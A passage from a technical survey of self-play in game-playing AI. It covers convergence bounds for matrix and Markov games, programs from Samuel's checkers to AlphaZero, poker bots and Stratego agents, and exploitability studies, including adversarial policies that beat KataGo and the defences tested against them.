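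Reaching $t^{-1/2}$ in every game takes more care. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, give an example in which the entries are the row player's losses and $u$ is small and unknown:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\1&0&-u\\0&u&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If both players take their third action, the gap is $2u$. To find out how large that gap is, they must try pairs in which one player takes the second action and the other takes the third, which have a gap of $1+u$. The players therefore can't judge the good strategies without sometimes playing bad ones.

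Each player could address this by acting at random in a share $q$ of rounds, but the resulting rate would be no better than with hidden actions. A pair of actions that neither player favours would come up in only about $q^2$ of rounds, so the error in its estimated payoff would be about $1/(q\sqrt t)$. This error equals the loss from exploring, $q$, when $q=t^{-1/4}$.

Hait and colleagues explore more selectively. Their players estimate the payoff matrix from the latest stretch of play, solve the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty, and keep the resulting strategies for a stretch twice as long. The penalty makes an action's probability roughly inversely proportional to how much worse it looks than the best action. With high probability, the gap is of order $d^2/\sqrt t$ in every round. In experiments on security games, the method converged faster than simple exploration and than methods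 that ignore the opponent's actions.

*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improved this to $\sqrt{d/t}$, which is the best possible up to logarithms. This is because, if all columns of the matrix are identical, the row player has to find the best of $d$ actions from noisy samples, which takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

The table gives the bounds for matrix games, leaving out constants and logarithms.

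| Method | Opponent's actions | Gap after $t$ rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 with $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | Hidden | $d^{1/2}t^{-1/8}$ | $10^{16}$ |
| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | Hidden | $d^{1/5}t^{-1/5}$ | $10^{7}$ |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | Hidden | $d^{2}t^{-1/4}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Hait and colleagues, 2026 | Visible | $d^{2}t^{-1/2}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Zhang, 2026 | Visible | $d^{1/2}t^{-1/2}$ | $10^{4}$ |

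The method with the best exponent for hidden actions has the worst bound in this example, because of the factor $d^2$. Its bound is smaller than the 2025 method's only when the target gap is below $d^{-7}$. Zhang worked out the factor $d^2$ from the published proof, which was not optimised to keep it small.

Constant factors also matter. Zhang's method for visible actions works in phases that each halve the guaranteed gap. With ten actions per player and a 1% chance of failure, the first phase takes at least 65 million rounds and lowers the guaranteed gap only from 2 to 1.

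In Markov games, Nash-VI uses visible actions to keep the average gap of the policies it plays at order $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes. Some of those policies may still be bad, because optimistic methods explore by occasionally playing bad actions. Hait and colleagues cite a proof that these methods can fail to converge in every round, even for a single agent choosing among fixed actions.

### Does ARTD reach the limit?

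The lower bound for matrix games is relevant to ARTD because a matrix game is a Markov game with one state. The hitting-time assumption then holds with $L=0$, and setting $\gamma=0$ removes future rewards from the objective.

ARTD's theorem holds with high probability, whereas the lower bound concerns the root-mean-square gap, but the theorem also implies a bound on that gap. ARTD doesn't take the allowed failure probability as an input, and its bound grows only like a power of the logarithm as that probability shrinks, so the theorem can be applied at each round $t$ with a failure probability of $1/t$. Failures then add at most order $1/t$ to the mean square, which is less than the $t^{-1/2}$ from the rest. ARTD's root-mean-square gap is therefore of order $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound's dependence on $t$.

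The same conversion doesn't work for Fiegel and colleagues' 2026 matrix-game method, because its players choose the failure probability before they start. If they choose 1%, the theorem allows a 1% chance that the gap stays near 1 forever, so its bound on the root-mean-square gap never falls below 0.1.

The bounds match only in their dependence on $t$. The hard game has one state and two actions per player, so it doesn't show whether the factors of $A+B$, $L$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$ in ARTD's bound are necessary. For the expected gap, the lower bound for matrix games is $t^{-1/3}$, while ARTD's guarantee is still $t^{-1/4}$. After a million rounds, these rates are 0.01 and about 0.03, ignoring constants.

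Strictly, the theorem of Fiegel and colleagues doesn't cover ARTD, because it assumes that nobody, including the max-player, observes the max-player's actions, while an ARTD player learns from its own. In principle, a max-player could use its record of its own actions to learn something about $\theta$ and signal it through its play. ARTD doesn't do this, so there is little reason to expect it to beat the limit, but the published proof doesn't rule that out.

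## Which game-playing programs were trained by self-play, and how?

The methods with guarantees keep a table with an entry for every state, so they can't run on a game as large as backgammon or chess. The programs that made self-play famous replace the table with a formula or a neural network, which lets them evaluate positions they have never seen, but the proofs no longer apply. Nearly all of these programs train both sides under a single system, so they count as centralised, although few use the opponent's actions the way Nash-VI does.

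### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program in the 1950s that improved by playing a copy of itself. It scored positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. One copy adjusted its weights during play, moving its score for a position towards the score it got by searching several moves ahead. The other kept its weights fixed until the first could beat it, then adopted the first copy's weights. After eight to ten hours of machine time, the program played better than Samuel. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong American player, but it later lost to the world's best players.

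TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s, used one neural network to play both sides of backgammon, a game in which both players see the whole board. For each roll of the dice, it scored the position after every legal move and chose the best move. It then moved its estimate of the winning chances in the old position towards its estimate for the new one. An early version trained on 300,000 games and lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. A later version trained on 1.5 million games and lost one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. The program never explored on purpose, but the dice led to many different positions, which probably helped.

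### Why Go and chess need no randomised play

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. It first learned to imitate the moves of human experts and then improved by playing itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, as learning from self-play alone. One version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

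Go has two properties that make it suitable for this approach: the players take turns, and both see everything. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, write the value of a position in such a game, from the viewpoint of the player to move, as

$$V^\star(s)=\max_a\big[R(s,a)-\gamma V^\star(f(s,a))\big],$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign appears because the opponent moves next, and a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player. This is the backward calculation for Markov games, with a maximum in place of the value of a matrix game. Some single move always attains the maximum, so the player never has to mix.

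Matching pennies shows why both properties matter. If the max-player puts its coin down first, face up, the min-player always picks the other side, so the game is worth 0 to the max-player. Tossing the coin wouldn't help, because the min-player sees how it landed before replying. But if the max-player puts the coin face down, the game is ordinary matching pennies again, even though the players still take turns. Poker and Stratego are also turn-taking games with hidden information, and good players have to randomise.

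### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero extends AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a single neural network that plays both sides. Given a position, it outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move and a value $v$ that predicts the result for the player to move. Training repeats the following steps:

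1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, which the network then evaluates.
2. It turns the number of visits to each move into probabilities $\pi$, and draws its move from them.
3. When the game ends, it labels every position in it with $\pi$ and with the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and $-1$ for a loss.
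4. It adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce $(z-v)^2-\pi^\top\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $c$ is a small constant.
5. It plays the next games with the updated network.

Within a simulation, the search picks the move with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\;p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found after the move so far, $N$ counts visits, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant. After 100 visits to a position, a move with probability 0.5 gets a bonus of $5c_{\text{puct}}$ if it is untried and $0.1c_{\text{puct}}$ if it has been tried 49 times. An untried move with probability 0.01 also gets $0.1c_{\text{puct}}$. The search therefore starts with the moves to which the network gives high probability and tries others if those have low average values.

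Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the 800 simulations visit them 100, 600 and 100 times. The targets are then 0.125, 0.75 and 0.125, so training raises the probability of the second move. The next search from a similar position starts from this better guess and can use more of its simulations to look deeper. If the network predicts $v=0.2$ and the player goes on to win, training also raises the value estimate.

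The bonus resembles the optimism of VI-ULCB in that it shrinks as a move gets more visits. But it lasts for only one search, and its size depends on the probability the network assigns to the move rather than on an error bound. During training, AlphaZero samples its moves and adds noise at the start of each search, only to make the games more varied. In matches it always plays the move with the most visits.

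Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 of Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs) to generate games and 64 newer ones to update the network.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
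| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after three days' training |

The chess and shogi opponents, Stockfish and Elmo, were computer champions in games where programs already outplayed people. The Go opponent was the version of AlphaGo Zero that had won 100–0.

AlphaGo Zero used a rule much like Samuel's. The best player so far generated all the training games, and a new network replaced it only after winning at least 55% of the games in a test match. AlphaZero dropped the test and always generated games with its latest network. Both programs were given the rules, so they could look ahead from any position. In the theory's terms, they had a simulator, which the optimistic algorithms do not use.

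### Poker

Poker programs came closer to running an algorithm with a convergence proof. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, used *counterfactual regret minimisation*. The program plays both sides and tracks each action's regret at every decision point, meaning how much better that action would have done than the program's actual play. It then favours the actions with the most regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies converge to equilibrium, because low regret at each decision point implies low regret for the whole strategy.

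No-limit Texas hold'em for two players has about $10^{161}$ decision points, so Libratus ran this method on a simplified game that grouped similar hands and bet sizes. While playing a hand, it solved a more detailed version of the rest of that hand. The convergence proof applies directly only to the simplified game. Libratus used millions of processor-core hours. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

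Pluribus (2019), by Brown and Sandholm, plays six-player poker, where low regret does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium as it does in two-player zero-sum games. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute on one 64-core server. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

These programs work because poker has relatively few possible hidden situations. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the most successful search methods for games with hidden information need more computation as the number of possible hidden situations grows. A Texas hold'em player can hold any of 1,326 hands, whereas in Stratego, a board game in which each player conceals the types of 40 pieces, there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements.

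### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight over a map, and each team sees only the area near its own units. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained OpenAI Five to play it by policy gradient (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Copies of one network with about 159 million parameters controlled every hero. The latest version played itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%. The reward included points for actions such as collecting resources, and the designers subtracted the other team's reward from each team's own to keep the game zero-sum.

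Training took ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations a second for 24 hours). In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing. The matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

DeepMind's AlphaStar came closest to training separate learners. It plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game in which players can't see most of what their opponents do. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a network to imitate human replays, which alone put it above 84% of ranked players (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). They feared that self-play from scratch would never find some strategies. A player who has mastered ground units does worse at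 first when building aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to use aircraft well.

Twelve agents then trained in a league, each on 32 TPUs for 44 days. Training also added almost 900 saved copies of the agents as opponents, to counter the cycling that plain self-play can cause. Each agent had its own parameters and learned from its own games. But the system as a whole was centralised, because one procedure chose every agent's opponents and the value estimates used both players' observations during training. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official ladder.

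### Stratego

DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego without search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that the game tree has about $10^{535}$ nodes, $10^{175}$ times as many as for Go. One network plays both sides, regularised towards a reference strategy. Once its strategy settles, that strategy becomes the new reference and training continues. Over 7.21 million training steps of 768 games each, DeepNash played about 5.5 billion games. It won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people on the Gravon website and reached third place there, though the best human players were still stronger.

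Ataraxos, by Sokota and colleagues, overtook them. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The series lasted three weeks and Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt, so he could look for weaknesses between games. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Ataraxos also learned from 163 million games, about one thirtieth as many as DeepNash, in a week on 16 graphics processors, at a total cost of a few thousand dollars. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both players use the same two networks. Ataraxos starts training with strong regularisation and large updates, then reduces both on a fixed schedule. Theorists reached a similar rule for matrix games with hidden actions. Sokota and colleagues chose their schedules by experiment. They found that the program improved quickly at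 first but became too predictable if they reduced the regularisation too fast, and that its playing strength stayed underdeveloped if they reduced it too slowly.

Ataraxos also searches during a match. A separate network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program samples many possible arrangements from this network and plays out the candidate moves from each, up to 40 moves ahead. It then applies one more update, like those used in training, to its policy for the current decision and samples its move from the updated policy. Unlike AlphaZero, it still randomises its moves during a match, because an opponent who could predict them could infer its pieces.

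### Real-time games, robots and language models

Self-play for real-time games also now takes less computation. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for an online strategy game in which two players move simultaneously and see only the land near their own. The network has 15 million parameters and trained for seven days on four graphics processors. It started from random play, was rewarded only for winning or losing, and played only against its latest version. On the public ladder it won 946 of 1,147 games, and it beat the two strongest human players by 189–67 and 32–18.

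A network that moves at random almost never captures the opponent's base. To help it explore, Straka and colleagues started games with the bases two to six squares apart and moved them up to 28 squares apart as the program improved. The theory of independent policy gradient gives a reason to do this, since its guarantee requires games to start often enough in the states that matter. The theorem doesn't cover this program, though, because both sides share one network and learn at the same speed.

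In matches, their program uses an average of its network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. From round 4,000 on, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one at every checkpoint, by an average of 65 Elo points (a win rate of about 59%). By the end the lead had shrunk to 32 points. The theorems' guarantee is for the average policy, so it doesn't cover a network with averaged parameters. Sokota and colleagues also found that an averaged network was at least as strong as the latest one and varied less between runs.

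In 2024 Tuomas Haarnoja and co-authors at Google DeepMind used self-play in simulation to train small humanoid robots to play one-against-one football. The policy practised against earlier versions of itself, and the researchers then ran it on real robots without further training. The robots walked almost three times as fast as they did with a hand-written controller. This speed comparison measures how well the robots move, but is little evidence of how good their strategy is.

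Designers usually train language models on games to teach skills that carry over to other tasks. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains one model to play both sides of simple zero-sum games, including noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker with hidden cards. After each game, policy gradient makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely. Moving first can be an advantage, so the method compares each player's result with the average for players in the same seat. The model's scores rose on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, even though it had practised only the games. Models that trained against a fixed opponent learned to exploit that opponent and then stopped improving.

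A 2024 method had copies of one language model play both sides of Adversarial Taboo, in which one speaker knows a secret word and tries to make the other say it without realising it. This model also did better on reasoning tests afterwards. In both cases the evidence is limited to test results, and nobody has shown that the models play close to an equilibrium of a large language game.

### Can self-play do without search?

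AlphaZero's search is expensive, because each move in training needs hundreds of network evaluations. In September 2026 Boige and colleagues tested how well a program can learn without it. Their method, *approximate value iteration*, has one network that estimates values. In each position, it evaluates the position after every legal move and takes the best result as the training target:

$$y(s)=\max_a\big[R(s,a)-\gamma V_\theta(f(s,a))\big].$$

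The program usually plays the move it estimates to be best and otherwise plays a random one, and it trains the network to match the targets. This is the backward calculation with a network instead of a table, applied only to the positions that come up in play. Unlike the exact calculation, it isn't guaranteed to work, and researchers had reason to expect it to fail, since training a network on its own estimates can make the errors grow without limit.

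Boige and colleagues compared value iteration with their own implementation of AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. Perfect solvers exist for both games, so the researchers could measure errors exactly. In 20 training runs on each game, value iteration never diverged, and its value estimates were more accurate than AlphaZero's even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations per move.

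In direct matches, with a win counting 1 and a loss $-1$, value iteration averaged $-0.09$ against that version of AlphaZero at Connect Four and $+0.38$ at Hex. Hex has no draws, so value iteration won about 69% of its Hex games. It evaluated at most 7 positions per move at Connect Four and 49 at Hex, compared with 512 for AlphaZero. Training for Connect Four took about two hours, compared with two days for AlphaZero, although the machines differed.

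The better estimates are probably due partly to the training target. AlphaZero learns from the final results of games between imperfect players who sometimes try random moves, so a good position gets a bad label whenever someone later blunders. Value iteration instead assumes the best move at each step. Boige and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, that errors may partly cancel because an estimate that is too high for one player becomes too low for the other one move earlier.

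In the larger games, Othello and nine-by-nine Go, value iteration without search lost to MiniZero, an open version of AlphaZero that ran 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero played better when Boige and colleagues replaced the values in its search with those from their own network. Search therefore still helps in a match, even if a program can learn good values without it. They didn't test chess or full-size Go.

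### How many games would the theory ask for?

Every upper or lower bound on the number of games needed to solve a Markov game grows at least in proportion to the number of states. States are harder to count when some information is hidden from the players, so for Stratego the table gives the number of nodes in the game tree instead.

| Program | Games played | Size of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, Connect Four | $10^{7}$ | $10^{12}$ |
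| TD-Gammon | $10^{6}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| AlphaZero, Go | $10^{7}$ | $10^{170}$ |
| Ataraxos | $10^{8}$ | $10^{535}$ |
| DeepNash | $10^{10}$ | $10^{535}$ |

For Connect Four, the number of games played is five orders of magnitude smaller than the number of states. The factors for the number of moves and an accuracy of 0.1 widen the gap by about three more. For Go, the gap is more than 160 orders of magnitude. AlphaZero doesn't have to learn the rules from play, but this hardly narrows the gap, because the exact backward calculation would still have to visit every position.

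The bounds hold for the worst possible game, in which one state gives no information about any other. In board games, positions are related, so a network that learns to defend a corner in one Go position can apply this to many others, which a table can't do.

Boige and colleagues also tested artificial games that remove most of this advantage, because the program's only input is the sequence of moves so far and the outcomes follow no pattern on a board. Value iteration again learned more accurate values than AlphaZero. But these games had at most about ten million final positions, so training could cover a large share of them. The result therefore doesn't show that self-play can succeed in a huge game where positions have nothing in common.

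## Does self-play in practice find strategies that cannot be exploited?

A program can have an excellent match record and still be highly exploitable, as one of the Q-learners in Littman's soccer game was. Researchers have since found the same kind of weakness in superhuman Go programs.

### Measuring exploitability

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define exploitability as half the duality gap. This is the average payoff of a best-responding opponent that plays each side in half the games. If a win counts 1 and a loss $-1$, an exploitability of 0.2 means this opponent could win 60% of games and lose 40%.

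In a small game, a program can calculate this number exactly. It fixes one player's policy, works out how likely each hidden situation is under that policy, and then moves backwards from the end of the game, choosing the other player's best action at each point. It has to visit every *information state*, meaning every combination of things a player could have seen and done so far. Most earlier papers gave exact figures only for tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, a form of poker with 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues wrote a faster program for five games with 6 to 27 million information states each. These games are liar's dice and versions of noughts and crosses and 3×3 Hex in which the players can't see each other's moves.

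Go is far too large for researchers to calculate exactly how exploitable a program is. Instead, they freeze the program and train a challenger against it, as Littman did. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a challenger that fails may just have been trained poorly.

### Improving for ever without getting stronger

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts by always choosing rock and then trains only against its latest self. Its best response changes to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each generation beats the one before it in every game, so rating each one against its predecessor would give the appearance of endless progress, even though the fourth generation is identical to the first.

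Players who learn by small gradient steps have the same problem. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, ran plain gradient self-play on rock-paper-scissors for 5,000 steps with ten random seeds. The final policies had an average duality gap of 1.999, out of a maximum of 2.

*Fictitious self-play* makes the learner train against all its past selves:

1. Put the current policy into a pool with all earlier ones.
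2. Before each training game, draw an opponent from the pool, with equal chances, and let it play the whole game.
3. Train a new policy until it is close to a best response to this mixture, then return to the first step.

The method outputs the mixture, not the newest policy. In exact form, this is fictitious play, so the mixture converges to equilibrium.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) choose the mixture more carefully:

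1. Play every policy in the pool against every other and enter the average results in a matrix.
2. Solve this matrix game, which gives an equilibrium mix of the policies in the pool.
3. Train a best response to that mix and add it to the pool.
4. Repeat until the new policy gains nothing against the mix.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss, the best opponent can earn the following per game:

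| Policies trained | Against the latest policy | Against the fictitious self-play mixture | Against the PSRO mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1/100 | 0 |

PSRO does worse than fictitious self-play after two policies, because the equilibrium in a pool of rock and paper is to always play paper, which loses to scissors. Once scissors joins the pool, the matrix game is the whole game, so PSRO has solved it. When two responses are equally good, fictitious self-play here takes the one it did not just play.

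Larger games have more than three strategies, and each new policy requires a full run of reinforcement learning. When Rudolph and colleagues ran exact fictitious play for 512 rounds on a version of noughts and crosses with hidden moves, the mixture still had an exploitability of 0.29. A variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the poker program Libratus, reached 0.0004 in the same number of rounds. Double oracle, the algorithm underlying PSRO, needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

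Fictitious self-play also wastes games, because many past selves are too weak or too strong for the learner to learn from (*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Prioritised* fictitious self-play picks harder opponents more often. For example, if the chance of meeting an opponent is proportional to the learner's loss rate against it, a learner that beats one past self in 90% of games and another in 40% meets the second six times as often.

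AlphaStar's league combined prioritised opponents with agents trained to find weaknesses. The *main agents* were the players DeepMind wanted to keep. They trained against themselves and against saved copies of everyone in the league. *Main exploiters* trained to beat the main agents, and *league exploiters* trained to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. An exploiter didn't have to play well in general, because a narrow trick that beat a main agent was enough to make that agent learn a defence. The exploiters serve the same purpose as PSRO's best responses, but the league never solves a matrix game and lacks exact double oracle's convergence proof.

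### The Go program that lost to a bad player

KataGo is an open-source Go program trained by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. Each adversary learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

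Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. They then prevented KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a second adversary, with less than 14% of KataGo's computing, that lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The second adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. An equilibrium player who took each colour equally often would win at least half its games against anyone.

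KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs easily beat the adversary, which is the same kind of cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. People have also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Unlike rock-paper-scissors, Go has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, so the need to randomise can't explain KataGo's weakness. A more likely cause is that KataGo rarely encountered such positions in self-play, because neither copy of it played that way.

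### Attempts at defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which was to start at most a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from positions with rings. For the second, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, in case the network's design caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

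| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's defended versions usually won more than 95% of games against the attacks they had trained against, and new attacks became harder to find. But the adversary that won 81% of games still used less than 5% as much computing as its victim. Another adversary, trained against the December 2023 version, won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

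These experiments also show that a failed attack can make a system look more robust than it is. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly, but the ninth adversary, which trained for longer, beat the KataGo versions from all three of those rounds even when they searched deeply.

With the network's design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning gives a program little reason to explore. They didn't test this directly. They suggest that PSRO or DeepNash's method might find and remove such attacks during training, but nobody in either study tried these methods on Go.

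### Independent learners and populations in a fighting game

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared independent and population methods on the video game Street Fighter II, with both players using the same character. Every method started from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent and used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a common form of policy gradient that limits how far one update can move the policy. The independent learners trained at the same time, either at the same speed or with one slow and one fast, as in the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues.

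Li and colleagues rated the best agents from each method with Elo scores, then froze the highest-rated ones and trained a PPO exploiter against each until the exploiter stopped improving. The table gives figures for the left and right players.

| Method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Slow and fast learner | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
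| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Starting policy | – | – | 0.99 / 0.99 |

On the left side, the league's best agent was rated 600 points above the best independent learner, a gap that predicts it would win about 97% of their games. But exploiters beat the two almost equally often, and the difference is too small to separate the methods, given three random seeds per method and a spread of up to 0.05. An exploiter would have won at most half its games against an equilibrium policy. Human players also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and throwing low kicks at the right moment.

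The league trained for 14 times as many steps as independent PPO, so its higher rating may come partly from more training. Li and colleagues stopped the independent learners when their ratings levelled off, so these learners were less likely to catch up with more training. But Li and colleagues used the same PPO settings for every method, and a rating that levels off in one run may rise again with different settings.

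### Seven thousand runs

Researchers had long assumed that ordinary policy gradient methods fail in games with hidden information, and had built more complicated methods on fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that nobody had tuned the simple methods properly.

They compared seven algorithms on their five games. Three were ordinary policy gradient methods: PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent, which penalises straying from a reference policy. The others were neural fictitious self-play, PSRO, ESCHER (based on regret minimisation) and R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 random settings with three seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds so that a lucky first run couldn't decide the result. In total, they did 7,000 runs of ten million steps each.

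The three policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD came close in some games. ESCHER did badly everywhere, and PSRO did badly except in one version of Hex, where it sometimes found an exact equilibrium. Unusually, the first player in that game can guarantee a win without randomising.

The *entropy bonus*, a reward for playing unpredictably, made a large difference. The best results came with weights between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use 0 to 0.01 by default. A large bonus mostly slows the learner down in a single-agent problem, but in a zero-sum game it provides the regularisation that makes the players' strategies spiral inwards. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that a regularised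 policy gradient method comes close to a regularised equilibrium at some point during self-play. Such proofs do not cover the four-player card game Big 2, but *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) also reports the best results for PPO at a weight of 0.05.

The comparison slightly favours the policy gradient methods. Rudolph and colleagues centred their search for the entropy weight on a value that had already worked for magnetic mirror descent, while the rival methods mostly started from the defaults in their software. Ten million steps may also be too few for PSRO, which must divide them among many best responses. Four of the five games are closely related, and the test left out dozens of newer variants of PSRO and fictitious self-play.

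A method can do better than the alternatives without being close to equilibrium. In the same study, magnetic mirror descent had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in noughts and crosses with hidden moves and 0.20 in a version of Hex. Exact solvers that go through the whole game reached values below 0.002 in both.

### Results from 2026

An entropy bonus pulls the policy towards playing every action equally often, including actions that are always bad. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) instead pulls it towards a running average of the network's past parameters. As the policy drops a bad action, the average slowly drops it too, but keeps some weight on the good actions the policy has been cycling between.

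One paper tests its method on a biased form of rock-paper-scissors, with 24 seeds per method. In the basic version of this game, the method did no better than an ordinary entropy bonus. It did better when the game included a "forfeit" action that is always worse than losing. The gap grew when players had to move across a small grid to pick rock, paper or scissors and forfeited if they didn't arrive in time. The paper's method learned this grid game within two million steps, while players trained with an entropy bonus that shrank at a steady rate learned almost nothing for seven million steps.

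Savcı used a similar running average in small-scale experiments on board games and measured how often a newly trained exploiter beat the resulting agent.

| Game | Running average | Plain self-play | Fictitious self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Othello | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Animal Shogi (3×4 board) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Hex (11×11) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

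In Animal Shogi, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit and also beat the regularised players head to head. Its exploitability fell steadily during training there but stayed high in Connect Four and Othello. Regularisation therefore seems to help only if plain self-play gets stuck or cycles. However, the exploiters were weak. They trained for only 400 updates, and a true best response that played both sides equally often would win at least as many games as it lost. The win rates of 0.25 and 0.43 probably depend as much on the exploiter as on the policy.

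*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reports a further gain from central information. Each player acts on what it can see, but a value network used only in training has access to the whole game. The network estimates the value of every action, so the learner can average over the moves players might make next instead of relying on the one they happened to make. This matters more in games than in single-agent problems because equilibrium players still randomise after learning has finished. In three games with hidden information, exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than for tuned versions of PPO and three other methods, with about 5% more computation.

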